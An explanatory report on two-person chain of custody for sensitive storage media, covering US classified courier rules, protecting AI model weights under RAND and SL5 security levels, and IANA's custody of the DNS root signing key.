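# Two-person chain of custody for moving sensitive storage media and hardware

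## What chain of custody is and what a second person adds

A chain of custody is a continuous record of who held an object, when, where and in what condition. At every handover, both the person handing it over and the person receiving it acknowledge the transfer. Police keep such records for evidence, laboratories for blood samples, and armies for secret documents. The two-person form adds a rule that nobody is ever alone with the object.

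Take a single storage drive that leaves one building in the morning and reaches another, across town, in the afternoon. Someone pulls it out of a server, packs it, drives it over and hands it to someone at a loading dock, who installs it. Five things can go wrong on the way:

- Loss. The courier leaves the case in a taxi, or the dock puts it on the wrong pallet. The trace is an absence, provided that somebody at the far end expects a drive.
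- Theft. This also leaves an absence, and sometimes an injured driver.
- Copying. Somebody connects the drive to a laptop for a few hours and puts it back. It arrives with the right serial number and every bit in place. Many drives count their running hours and power-ups, so a careful receiver might find a clue there, but nothing is missing.
- Alteration. Somebody changes the stored data, or the firmware (the built-in software that runs the drive). If the sender computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, the receiver can compute it again and spot changed data. Malicious firmware can survive that check, since it controls what the drive returns when the receiver reads it.
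- Substitution. A different drive arrives under the same label. The trace lies in whatever the forger could not reproduce, such as the contents or a secret key inside the device.

Recent news coverage has focused on theft. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an expert estimate that over $100 million in components has been stolen since June 2026. In two recent Californian cases, according to Dagens PS's *AI-servrar är det nya guldet*, which relays reporting by *Wired*, attackers rammed the security vehicles escorting trucks, and the trucks disappeared with equipment worth millions of dollars. Thefts like these are obvious even without a seal. A thief who wants the data has good reason to avoid such attention, and copying the data leaves no drive missing.

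### The four parts of custody

Custody starts with an authorized holder, a named person who is allowed to have the drive and is responsible for it. The US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) calls this accountability, meaning that the holder must safeguard the item and answer to the proper authority for its loss or misuse. During the trip, the holder can notice a stranger at the dock or refuse an odd request to hand over the case, whereas the other three parts of custody mostly produce evidence for later.

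A seal on the container reveals an opening that no witness reported, such as one in a hotel room while the courier slept. Seals are also the main defense against unnoticed copying, because a drive that has been copied still passes every count and serial number check. Separate tests have measured how reliably seals do this.

The signed log records serial numbers, seal numbers, times and handovers. Anyone who reads it can spot problems such as a forty-minute drive that took three hours or a handover with only one signature. The log also shows which seal was used on which trip. Without a recorded seal number, a thief can cut the seal and close the case with another from the same box, and the receiver will see an intact seal.

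The last part is reconciliation on arrival, when the receiver compares what arrived with what was sent. Someone has to check for missing drives because a drive that never arrives leaves no broken seal, and its log looks fine up to the last signature.

Reconciliation can reveal a theft without identifying the thief, as a Victorian robbery shows. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, describes a shipment of gold worth £12,000 that left London for Paris in 1855. It travelled in safes with two locks each, and the railway kept the keys at stations so that nobody on the train could open the safes. Staff weighed the three boxes of gold in London, and bank officials who weighed them again at Boulogne found one about forty pounds light and the other two slightly heavy. Comparing the weights exposed the theft, and investigators narrowed it to the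 stretch between London and Folkestone. But they caught nobody until a career criminal, Edward Ager, confessed sixteen months later to take revenge on a co-conspirator. He had used wax impressions of both keys, one from an accomplice inside the company and one that he made himself from a key in an unlocked cupboard. The original keys had stayed where they belonged, so counting them would not have revealed the copying.

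Seals, logs and counts all depend on the honesty of the person who handles them. A lone courier can copy the drive before sealing the case, or cut the seal later, fit a new one and log its number as the original. When one person produces all the records, a match between them proves very little.

### Two-person integrity

Two-person integrity is a rule that two authorized people must be present whenever the protected item is accessible, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. US government documents use several names for roughly this idea. The fullest definition is the entry for *two-person control* in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It requires at least two authorized people to continuously watch and control the material. Each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task and must know the security requirements.

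The term "two-person integrity" comes from COMSEC, the US government's system for protecting cryptographic keys and equipment, where it applies to items including Top Secret keys. A Navy training text, *TWO-PERSON INTEGRITY*, calls for two people to be constantly present during handling and for two combination locks on the container, with no single person ever having both combinations. NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)* applies a similar rule to rooms. Whenever anyone is inside, two or more cleared people must be there, within sight of each other.

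Definitions of the two-person rule can easily omit detection. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* only rules out unrestricted access by a lone individual to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset, although Pedersen notes that the department's manual expects both people to recognize wrong acts. He found no such requirement in a 1979 report for the Naval Surface Weapons Center, which mentions a "two-man rule", but did find one in later Air Force instructions. He takes this change to mean that watching a colleague was no longer considered enough.

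Some common arrangements look like two-person integrity but provide much less security. Two signatures on a form are the weakest. Two bank officials can sign a large check hours apart, and two managers can approve the shipment of a drive that neither of them ever sees, which does nothing to stop the courier from copying it in his car. NIST also uses the term *dual authorization* inconsistently. Its glossary entry requires the presence and actions of two people, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a NIST control that treats the term as another name for two-person control and requires only two approvals. A company that claims to have "two-person control" could mean either.

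Split keys or combinations do more, since neither holder can open the safe alone. But they protect only the door. Once both people have turned their keys, one can leave the other alone with the contents. People also relax the rule out of politeness. Pedersen quotes a 1904 committee of the American Bankers' Association, which complained that attendants at safe-deposit vaults handled both keys, sometimes with the customer out of sight. And as Ager showed, a thief can copy both halves.

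An escort travels with a shipment or stays with a visitor to keep them under observation. An escort who doesn't understand the work can see that a technician is replacing a drive, but can't tell whether it is the right drive or whether the small circuit board between the drive and its connector belongs there. Thiergart and colleagues treat two-person presence and escorting as separate requirements. In the rooms that house protected AI systems, two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort who holds that clearance. A clearance is evidence that an escort is trustworthy, but recognizing a bad repair takes separate training.

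### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose that one custodian in 100 is corrupt. If two custodians become corrupt independently of each other, the chance that both are corrupt is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower than the chance that a lone courier is corrupt.

Independence is a generous assumption. People recruit their friends, colleagues share grievances, and a corrupt custodian with influence over the roster will choose his partner. If a corrupt custodian's partner is also corrupt one time in five, the chance becomes 1/100 × 1/5, or one in 500, and the improvement is only fivefold. (These inputs are illustrations. They are not measured rates.)

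The NIST control on dual authorization suggests rotating duties to reduce the risk of collusion. In the model, rotation affects the one-in-five figure because a corrupt custodian can no longer choose a partner. The drawback is that rotation can pair two corrupt custodians by chance. With 20 custodians, two of them corrupt, random pairing puts those two together on an average of one trip in 190, so there is about a 41% chance that it happens at least once in 100 trips. They might not recognize each other as corrupt, however.

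The biggest omission is the second person who isn't paying attention. The calculation so far assumes that an honest partner always notices. Let p be the chance that any given custodian is corrupt, b the chance that both are, and a the chance that an honest partner misses a wrong act. The chance that a pair lets one through is then

b + 2a(p − b)

where the 2 appears because either of them could be the corrupt one. Adding a second custodian also adds a second potential thief. If honest partners miss one wrong act in ten, the independent pair goes from one in 10,000 to about one in 480, and the pair with the one-in-five link goes from one in 500 to about one in 280. If they miss half, the formula gives exactly p, whatever the value of b, and the pair is no safer than a lone courier. This is a bit harsh, since it assumes that a corrupt custodian tries his luck regardless of company, and a colleague's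 presence surely deters some people. Still, at these numbers a drowsy partner does more damage than a moderate amount of collusion. Pedersen relays advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency that members of two-person teams should switch with each other to reduce complacency.

The model also leaves out coercion, which can defeat the safeguard even when both custodians are honest and awake. Pedersen opens his history with two such cases. In 1983 an insider told robbers which two guards at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow held the keys and combinations to the vault, and the robbers poured flammable liquid over both men until they gave in. In 2004 a gang threatened the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast, who both had vault keys, and left with £26.5 million. Probabilities like one in 100 describe corruption that strikes at random, but a capable attacker deliberately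 targets the two people needed.

### Model weights, encryption and the security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, he then needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). He can then use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. A single stolen copy works as well as the original, can be copied again, and can't be recalled. RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also put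 the size of frontier models in the terabytes, which makes them awkward to sneak out over a monitored network, but a single large data-center drive holds tens of terabytes.

Encryption at rest scrambles the data on a drive so that nobody can read it without the key. The key is typically only 32 bytes, so the owner can keep it somewhere else, such as in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys internally without releasing them in readable form. The drive and the key then have separate chains of custody, and a thief needs both. RAND includes best-effort encryption of weights in its lowest security level and adds a key management system for all keys at the next level. However, a running server must have the key available, so encryption at rest mainly protects a drive that is switched off. A thief who copies the encrypted data can also keep it for years in the hope that the key leaks.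 Ordinary disk encryption doesn't prove that nobody has changed the data, so alteration and substitution still need their own checks.

RAND's security levels describe how strong an attacker a system should withstand. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and sorted the defenses into five levels. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Because the levels below SL3 don't cover insiders, a company could meet SL2 without having planned for a corrupt custodian. RAND states explicitly that its lists of measures are guidance and not a complete standard.

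The SL5 Standard attempts to specify the top security level in detail. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 and hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology. The only version so far is 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to NIST's catalogue of security controls and limited it to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. They plan for an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. According to the project's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5. Part of the draft applies directly to couriers, because it moves the largest transfers of weights between sites onto encrypted physical media.

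Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorization partly by the limits of private vetting. Because a company can't investigate its staff the way a government can, it should avoid relying on any one of them. That makes sense against ordinary corruption but is less reassuring against the adversary in their threat model. Both custodians go through the same thin vetting, and an intelligence service that can bribe one employee or plant one job candidate can probably do the same with a second. The first item on the draft's list of open questions is whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

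## Carrying classified documents and drives under United States rules

The United States sorts classified information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage a leak could do. Anyone who handles it must have a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a need to know, meaning their work requires that particular information.

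Every federal agency follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmission* section when moving classified documents and drives. Its *Safeguarding classified information* section adds duties for contractors, the private companies that do classified work. Both sections were current in July 2026. The military also has its own manuals. The main one dates from 2012, with changes up to July 2020. The Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2022) reprints it word for word, with some additions that bind only the Air Force.

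Suppose a contractor in Ohio has to get a Top Secret hard drive to an Air Force laboratory in Colorado, two days away by road.

### Permission and paperwork

A contractor needs written authorization from the government office that issued the contract before a Top Secret drive can leave. The company's Top Secret control official, who keeps the accountability records, must also number the drive and record its departure. The company counts its Top Secret material once a year, so a drive that left without an entry should show up as missing at the next count, which could be eleven months away.

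The sender is responsible for checking that the person in Colorado is authorized to have the drive and that the laboratory can store it properly. This is best done early, because a courier who arrives at a building without a suitable safe is still responsible for protecting the Top Secret drive.

The military treats hand-carrying by its own staff as a fallback. According to the Department of the Air Force manual, an official may authorize it only if the information isn't already available at the destination, secure electronic transmission isn't possible, and the destination has secure storage. The manual also ranks secure computer links above moving paper. The draft SL5 Standard instead puts the largest transfers of model weights on physical media.

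### What each level allows

Within the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations permits these methods:

- Top Secret: a direct handover between authorized people, the defense courier network or another authorized government courier service, a designated courier or escort with a Top Secret clearance, or approved secure communications. The Postal Service and commercial carriers are out, even if the carrier has a clearance.
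- Secret: all of the above, plus registered mail, Postal Service Express Mail, and cleared commercial carriers and messengers. An agency head can also approve overnight delivery by a company on a government-wide contract.
- Confidential: everything allowed for Secret, plus certified mail. First-class mail is allowed if the recipient is a government facility.

The rules for Secret material are much looser than those for Top Secret. The contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations don't require overnight delivery companies to hold a clearance, so a Secret drive can cross the country in an ordinary delivery van with nobody watching it. The drive is protected by its wrapping, automated tracking and an authorized person waiting to receive it. The sender can't use a street-side collection box or waive the signature, and the military manual requires the sender to confirm by phone or email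 that the package arrived on time. Foreign government information, NATO information and classified COMSEC material can't be sent this way.

The Ohio contractor can realistically either send its own employee or use the defense courier network. US Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM), which manages military shipping, runs the network under the Department of Defense's *Defense Courier Operations (DCO)* (2011), amended in 2017. A contractor can use the network only if its contract provides for it.

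The couriers are service members, normally of sergeant's rank or above. They have a Top Secret clearance and received no court-martial or lesser military punishment in the five years before they applied. They normally travel unarmed in peacetime. Their vehicles blend in with local traffic but have metal or steel mesh around the cargo, double locks and a hidden or remote device that can disable the vehicle.

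Each customer's account names at least two people who can hand over or collect packages and includes a sample of each person's signature. On delivery, the recipient shows photo identification and signs a manifest that lists every article by number. The courier compares the signature with the sample before releasing anything. Any one of the people named can collect a package alone, so the account does not provide two-person control.

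Some of the network's restrictions would complicate shipping computer hardware. It doesn't accept batteries that count as hazardous material or liquids of any kind, so a liquid-cooled server would presumably have to be drained first. Items that weigh over 300 pounds, or whose length, width and height add up to more than 90 inches, need advance arrangements.

### Wrapping the drive

Classified material that leaves a building needs two layers of wrapping. Both must hide the contents and provide reasonable evidence of any tampering. The inner layer shows the sender's and recipient's addresses, the classification and any warnings. The outer layer shows only the addresses, with nothing to indicate that the contents are classified. A thief therefore has no special reason to choose the package, and someone who opens it by mistake sees the classification before reaching the contents.

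If somebody carries the package by hand, a locked briefcase can serve as the outer layer. The military version has a serial number and a contact telephone number on the outside, and its key goes in a separate sealed envelope. The Department of Defense (2012) has a stricter manual for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that only people approved for a particular category may see. It requires reinforced or tamper-evident tape over every seam of both layers and prohibits masking and cellophane tape.

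None of these wrapping rules requires a numbered seal on the package. Someone with the same paper and tape could open the package, copy the drive and rewrap it, and the recipient would have to spot the difference by eye. The briefcase number would reveal tampering only if someone replaced the whole briefcase.

Wrapping requirements are looser for drives inside larger equipment. If the equipment is small enough to pack, its case can count as the inner layer. If the drive is inaccessible inside bulky equipment, the case can be the only layer. Both exceptions require that the case not reveal classified information to onlookers. A plain metal server easily meets that condition, even though its lid may come off with a few screws. Many servers also have drive bays that open from the front. A drive in one of those bays is hardly inaccessible, so the server should still get an outer layer.

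### Two days on the road

The contractor chooses a cleared employee as its courier. It briefs her on keeping the drive in her possession at all times and gives her an identification card with her photograph and the company's name. She also carries a copy of the inventory of what she is taking.

Military couriers get similar instructions in writing or in a briefing. They are personally liable for the material, can't discuss it in public and can't depart from the authorized schedule. Those who carry material regularly can get a courier card, which is valid for up to two years. SCI couriers also read extracts from the espionage laws and sign a certificate in front of a security official.

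The drive must go directly from one point to the other. Since the trip takes two days, the company must arrange overnight storage at a government installation or another contractor's cleared facility before she leaves. The military manual prohibits using hotel safes. The SCI manual also prohibits couriers from leaving packages in locked cars, car trunks, hotel rooms or train compartments.

If those plans fail, the SCI manual allows a stranded courier to store the package at a defense courier station and get a signed receipt. If there isn't a station nearby, she has to keep the package with her and safeguard it until the delay is over. A courier travelling alone might have to stay awake all night, or sleep and rely on the tape.

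In Colorado, the laboratory inspects the package for tampering, confirms the contents and acknowledges receipt. These checks suit documents better than drives. A recipient can leaf through a report to see whether a page is missing, but the regulation doesn't specify how to confirm the contents of a drive. Someone who only reads the serial number on the label has arguably complied, but wouldn't detect that the drive had been copied.

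When someone sends classified material to or from an Air Force unit by mail or carrier, the recipient has 15 business days to return the signed receipt form, or 30 outside the United States. A sender who relies on the form might not learn for three weeks that a drive is missing, although they can telephone sooner. The Air Force doesn't require this form when a courier hands the material to another authorized person, because the two meet in person.

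Drives holding sensitive compartmented information (SCI) don't necessarily have better records. The Department of Defense manual has staff handle removable hard drives as they would SCI documents, and it no longer requires individual accountability numbers for most of those documents, except material that senior intelligence officials have designated as accountable. The sending office keeps an inventory of each package until it has proof of delivery, but a drive stored for years may still have no accountability number.

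### One courier or two

A single cleared courier is enough for ordinary classified material, including Top Secret. The general regulation refers to "a designated courier or escort" and doesn't ask for a second person. The other rules vary:

| Situation | People needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-carrying Confidential, Secret or Top Secret material | One courier | Code of Federal Regulations |
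| A contractor's shipment under escort | Enough escorts for continuous surveillance, with no fixed number | Code of Federal Regulations |
| SCI within the local travel area | One courier, or more if the courier authority decides that the trip needs it | Department of Defense |
| SCI beyond the local travel area | One courier allowed, two recommended | Department of Defense |
| Defense courier network, when travellers appointed as temporary couriers have packages both in hand and in the aircraft's hold | At least two couriers | Department of Defense |
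| Defense courier network, certain nuclear command and control material | Two-person control | Department of Defense |
| Destruction of Top Secret material by a contractor | Two authorized people | Code of Federal Regulations |

The COMSEC rules require two people for Top Secret cryptographic keys. Special access programs, which put extra restrictions on selected secret projects, have their own courier guidance in the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), so the numbers in the table don't automatically apply to them.

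Even where the table shows two couriers, the second is often there for a reason other than watching the first. The SCI manual recommends a second courier in case of emergencies, presumably such as one courier falling ill far from home. The two couriers on the aircraft seem to divide the work, with one package in the cabin and others in the hold. The courier instruction reserves the term "two-person control" for nuclear command and control material specified by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

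The contractor rules require two people to destroy the Top Secret drive but let one person spend two days alone with it on the way to Colorado. One possible reason is that destruction leaves nothing to inspect, so a witness is the best evidence that it happened, whereas the recipient can check a delivered drive. This reasoning makes sense for theft and loss, but less sense for copying, which a lone courier has plenty of time to do.

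The rules for a lone courier rely heavily on her clearance. An SCI courier must already be authorized to access the material she carries, so if she wanted to leak it, she could have read it at her desk. I expect a second courier to add less protection in that case than for a courier who has no other access to the data.

The argument is weaker for a drive, which can hold far more than anyone reads at a desk, and weaker still for a private company that vets people less thoroughly than the government does.

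These numbers are all defaults. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding* section lets agency heads adopt alternative measures when operations require them, except for foreign government information. Agency heads have to document the change unless the situation is temporary and unique.

### Airports and borders

The contractor could also fly its courier to Denver. She would need a letter that identifies her, describes the package, lists the departure, destination and transfer points, and gives a telephone number for the company's security officer. The package normally goes through the X-ray machine. Its plain outer wrapping doesn't show that the contents are classified, so if a screener wants to open it, she has to explain that it contains classified government information and can't be opened.

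A military courier instead asks for the supervisor at the checkpoint and presents his identification and courier authorization. Once the supervisor confirms the authorization, the classified package is exempt from inspection, but the courier and his own belongings are not. If he has forgotten either document, the screeners treat the package like ordinary luggage.

Couriers can take SCI on a plane only in exceptional cases, when someone needs it urgently and no other approved method would get it there in time. Each trip by commercial airline requires a new letter, which can cover connecting flights and the return. Screeners may X-ray, flex, feel and weigh the envelope, and if they still have doubts, the courier doesn't board with it. The manual advises couriers to keep metal objects out of the envelopes because they might set off the screening equipment, but couriers carrying a hard drive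 can't follow that advice because the drive itself contains metal.

On direct flights, an agency head can approve a special container instead of a courier. The container must show evidence of any forced entry and have a high-grade combination padlock and an electronic seal that would reveal if someone had secretly opened it. When the defense courier network uses such a container, a courier accompanies it to and from the aircraft and oversees the loading, but nobody needs to fly with it.

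Foreign travel is harder because a courier has no guaranteed immunity from search, even by US customs. The Department of the Air Force manual allows hand-carrying on international commercial flights only as an exception, after travellers have exhausted the alternatives. The courier's letter describes each package, and the official who signs the letter also signs the packages.

If a customs officer asks about the contents, the courier shows the authorization and asks for the most senior official present. This is usually enough. If the official insists on looking inside, they open the package out of public view and the courier shows only as much as necessary. The courier then asks the official to reseal and sign the package and to record the opening on the paperwork, which makes it part of the custody record. The sender and the recipient both get written notice, so the recipient knows why the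 original seal is broken. For SCI, the home office has to be reasonably certain in advance that no inspector will open the package.

Handing material to a foreign government requires a signed receipt, with a few exceptions such as some governments' lowest-level information. The receipt records when responsibility passes from one government to the other.

### Freight

A rack of servers is too large for a courier to carry, so an escort travels with the shipment. The contractor must assign enough escorts to keep the shipment under continuous surveillance and give them written instructions before it leaves. The instructions cover the route, the people who may receive the shipment, the receipts, what to do in an emergency, and each escort's duties while moving, stopping, loading and unloading.

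USTRANSCOM's courier division decides the routing of Top Secret freight that needs an escort. Cleared trucking companies can carry Secret freight within the continental United States under what the military calls a protective security service, but only when other methods are impractical. Confidential freight can go with commercial carriers that provide a constant surveillance service.

Escorts don't have to watch the cargo during a flight or sea voyage if it is in a compartment that unauthorized people can't reach, or in a secure, safe-like container. The risk is greater on the ground, where baggage handlers and dock workers can get to it. When the defense courier network puts packages in an aircraft's hold, its couriers watch the cargo doors from when they open until they close and the aircraft starts to taxi, including at planned stops. Because of this, a temporary courier who only flies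 with the cargo needs only a Secret clearance, while one who carries packages by hand needs a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI.

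## The devices that sign the internet's root zone

The organization that holds the internet's most important signing key publishes its custody rules, along with the completed checklist and video from each time staff used the key. The US government publishes its custody rules but not the logs of particular shipments.

Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the numerical address behind a name like example.org. The DNS originally had no strong protection against forged answers, so an extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020) describes how these signatures form a chain of trust that starts at the root zone, the top level of the DNS. The first link is the root key signing key (KSK), which signs a set of working keys for each quarter. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, uses those working keys to sign the zone.

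The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) holds the private half of the KSK on behalf of a nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Someone who secretly copied it could sign keys of their own. If they could also intercept a victim's traffic, they could use DNS records with valid signatures to send the victim to a fake site. The people who depend on the key can't inspect the safes, so they need published evidence they can check.

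IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) says that "undetected" theft or misuse of the key is completely unacceptable. Detection matters because IANA can replace a key it knows was stolen, which an AI company can't do with stolen weights.

### Who can open what

IANA keeps the key at two facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each has a ceremony room, where people use the devices, and a safe room, a cage reachable only through the ceremony room. The cage contains two safes. The equipment safe holds the hardware security modules that contain the key. The credentials safe holds safe deposit boxes with the smartcards or similar devices that activate the modules.

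IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access like this:

| Role | What they hold | Entry to the two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The guard key, one of the two keys that open each deposit box | Only with an internal witness |
| Internal witness | Nothing; watches and attests that the ceremony followed the script | Ceremony room with an administrator of either kind, safe room with the ceremony administrator |
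| System administrator | Codes for programming the door and alarm systems | Ceremony room with an internal witness, safe room with the witness and the ceremony administrator |
| Safe controller 1 | The combination of the equipment safe | Only under escort |
| Safe controller 2 | The combination of the credentials safe | Only under escort |
| Crypto officer | The tenant key, the second key to one deposit box | Only under escort |

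The administrators and witnesses are trained staff. The crypto officers come from the wider technical community and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign, and no contract requiring them to attend. The rule against being alone applies for the whole visit, so one person can't let a colleague into the safe room and then leave. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) keeps these restrictions.

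It takes at least three people to reach a module. The administrator and the witness can get into the safe room, but they need the controller for the safe's combination, and the controller can't get into the room without them. Nobody may serve as a controller for both safes or at both facilities. Using the module also requires the other controller and three of the facility's seven crypto officers, each of whom opens a box together with the administrator. A signing ceremony requires at least nine people because the procedure adds a second witness and a system administrator.

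IANA's policy sets the officer's PIN to 11223344 on every smartcard, so the protection comes from custody of the cards. The cards stay in the same building as the modules, and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes that hold the cards. An administrator, a witness and both controllers could therefore break into the boxes without an outsider's help. The procedure includes a script for forcing a box open when an officer's key is unavailable. Thieves would leave behind damaged locks, door records and torn bags, so against a conspiracy of that size the officers' keys mainly make the theft visible.

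### The life of module 5W

Module 5W spent seven years in El Segundo. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists its introduction on 14 August 2019. The log from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 46* (2022) shows that it signed the keys for the last quarter of 2022. Its destruction was on the agenda for 12 August 2026. The custody steps below come from the 2022 procedure, so the module's delivery in 2019 may have differed in detail.

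The maker ships each module in a numbered tamper-evident bag and sends the module's serial number and the bag number separately. Staff check the module against both numbers in the ceremony room. Anyone who swapped the module in transit would need to match both numbers, and anyone who opened the bag would need a replacement bag with the same number.

The procedure makes comparing the numbers with the maker's optional, because only its capitalized words are binding. Staff "MUST" verify the serial number and the condition of the bag, but they only "should" make the comparison. A forger could therefore pass the mandatory checks with a perfect bag and a number of his own. The test requires four people, none of them a crypto officer, so the outsiders have to rely on the staff at this point.

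After the test, staff put the module in a new bag, log the bag number and lock the module away. When they first set it up for use, they check the bag and serial numbers against the acceptance test log. At later ceremonies, they check them against the record of the previous ceremony.

Packet Clearing House, which runs similar ceremonies for other parts of the DNS, has published scripts that show how this works. In its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2012), the administrator reads out the bag number, A3112570, and the serial number of the module inside, K1011066. An external witness checks that the bag number matches the script from the previous ceremony. In the *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), the same module comes out of a different bag, A3112573, because using the module requires cutting open its bag, and the module then needs a new one.

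Those two bag numbers are so close that the bags probably came from the same supply. A thief who took a new bag from that supply would also have to change the number in the earlier script. If the script is public, he can't change the copies other people have downloaded. The check still depends on how hard it is to open a bag without leaving traces.

Before anyone can leave an IANA ceremony, staff must put the equipment and credentials into signed and sealed bags and return them to the safes. Ceremonies normally alternate between the facilities, so the bags may stay there for months. El Segundo, for example, had no ceremony between 16 July 2025 and 11 February 2026, a gap of 210 days. The physical security policy recommends keeping security camera footage from between ceremonies for at least six months. If staff had found a torn bag that February, the footage from the first few weeks of the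 gap might already have been gone. Investigators would still have had the records of who entered, which IANA must keep for at least a year.

Maintenance is another opportunity for tampering, because people work on the safes between ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes an annotated script and footage from two cameras for each safe's maintenance in Culpeper the day before the ceremony.

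### Moving a key before anyone uses it

IANA's policy prohibits taking a device out of the facilities while it contains a key in current use. IANA therefore moves a new key from one facility to the other before putting it into service. Staff generated a new KSK in Culpeper on 26 April 2024 and installed it in El Segundo on 17 July. The 2010 and 2017 keys took the same route.

Staff make two encrypted backups for each facility. The older system stores them on smartcards and the newer one on small backup modules. Staff seal the backups in signed and labelled bags. The couriers must be staff who already have a trusted role in running the key. Every courier initials every package, and all of them check the bags on arrival. If IANA must also move pieces of the decryption key, it splits them among several people so that no courier can reassemble the key alone.

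The procedure recommends that couriers not travel as a group. This reduces the risk that one robbery or crash will affect all the packages, but it also means that a courier can be alone with a package for hours, which isn't two-person integrity. IANA relies instead on encryption and on being able to discard the key. If it loses track of any package, it must treat the key inside as compromised and never put it into service.

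IANA could recover from the loss with some time and another key generation ceremony, so a courier has little reason to explain away a damaged bag. Model weights are valuable as soon as training produces them, so a company can't discard them as easily. But it could apply the same rule to the encryption keys for its drives by delivering the keys before using them to encrypt anything.

According to slides hosted by NOG.FI, a Finnish group of network operators, the pandemic stopped outside representatives from travelling to IANA's ceremonies in 2020, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022. In the meantime, ICANN had to rely on remote attendance. An officer on a video call can't turn a key in a deposit box, so someone on site has to open it with the officer's key or by force. The officer can still watch and object, but no longer has physical control.

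IANA also reduced the number of ceremonies. It normally can't issue signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, but on 7 April 2020 it added an exception for disaster recovery. A ceremony on 23 April signed the keys for three calendar quarters, and the next ceremony, in February 2021, signed the keys for another three. From April 2020 to the end of 2021, IANA held three ceremonies instead of the usual seven.

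Signing ahead creates a new custody problem because IANA must protect the finished signatures until it can release them. Its rules now require tamper-evident bags for paper copies and encryption for digital ones. An exception also requires IANA and Verisign to agree, with senior management approval on both sides. A stolen signature would be much less useful than the key that made it, since it covers only one set of keys for up to 21 days.

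### A new manufacturer and a new key

Module 5W was a Keyper, the only suitable model that met the highest US certification level when IANA chose it. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* says IANA learned in April 2023 that the manufacturer would stop making Keypers and offer no successor. Keypers can't transfer their keys to another manufacturer's modules. This makes the keys harder to steal, but meant IANA couldn't change its hardware without also changing the KSK.

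IANA generated a new KSK on its Keypers that same month but later abandoned the key without using it. It had enough spare Keypers to continue for years but expected support for them to end. It chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 to replace them, partly because the built-in screen lets people in the room see what the device is doing.

The new modules have a lower certification level. ICANN thinks the main difference is that a module certified at the top level keeps monitoring for intrusion when it is switched off, and erases its keys if it detects any. This requires constant power, and ICANN warns that a long-life battery can be a single point of failure. ICANN also argues that it would respond to a physical break-in the same way with either type of module.

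That argument is convincing for an obvious break-in, after which IANA would presumably replace the key anyway, but weaker for a secret opening by insiders. A module that erased itself would protect the key and reveal the attempt, as a policy against undetected theft requires. Without that feature, IANA depends more on the bags and safes.

The change also made the credentials at the two facilities identical, so a set stolen in Virginia would match the set in California. ICANN accepts this because each officer's key still opens a box at only one facility.

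IANA first published the new key in the root zone on 11 January 2025, to give computers time to add it to their trusted keys. ICANN (2026) warned that name lookups could fail on systems that hadn't updated by the changeover in October. At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) in August, staff and officers prepared signatures for going ahead with the changeover, postponing it and backing out of it, so that the operators would have each option ready.

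The changeover, called a rollover, took place as planned on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that it was complete, although ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). This was the second rollover since the KSK went into use in 2010. The first was in 2018. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

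Almost two and a half years passed between generating the new key and using it. An emergency replacement would presumably be faster, but a thief could do a lot of damage before every computer stopped trusting the stolen key.

### Destroying old modules

Under the 2022 procedure, staff erase a retired module and verify the reset. Physical destruction is optional, but IANA usually does it. Witnesses can't see the memory inside a module, so destroying the hardware helps protect the data if the erasure failed without anyone noticing.

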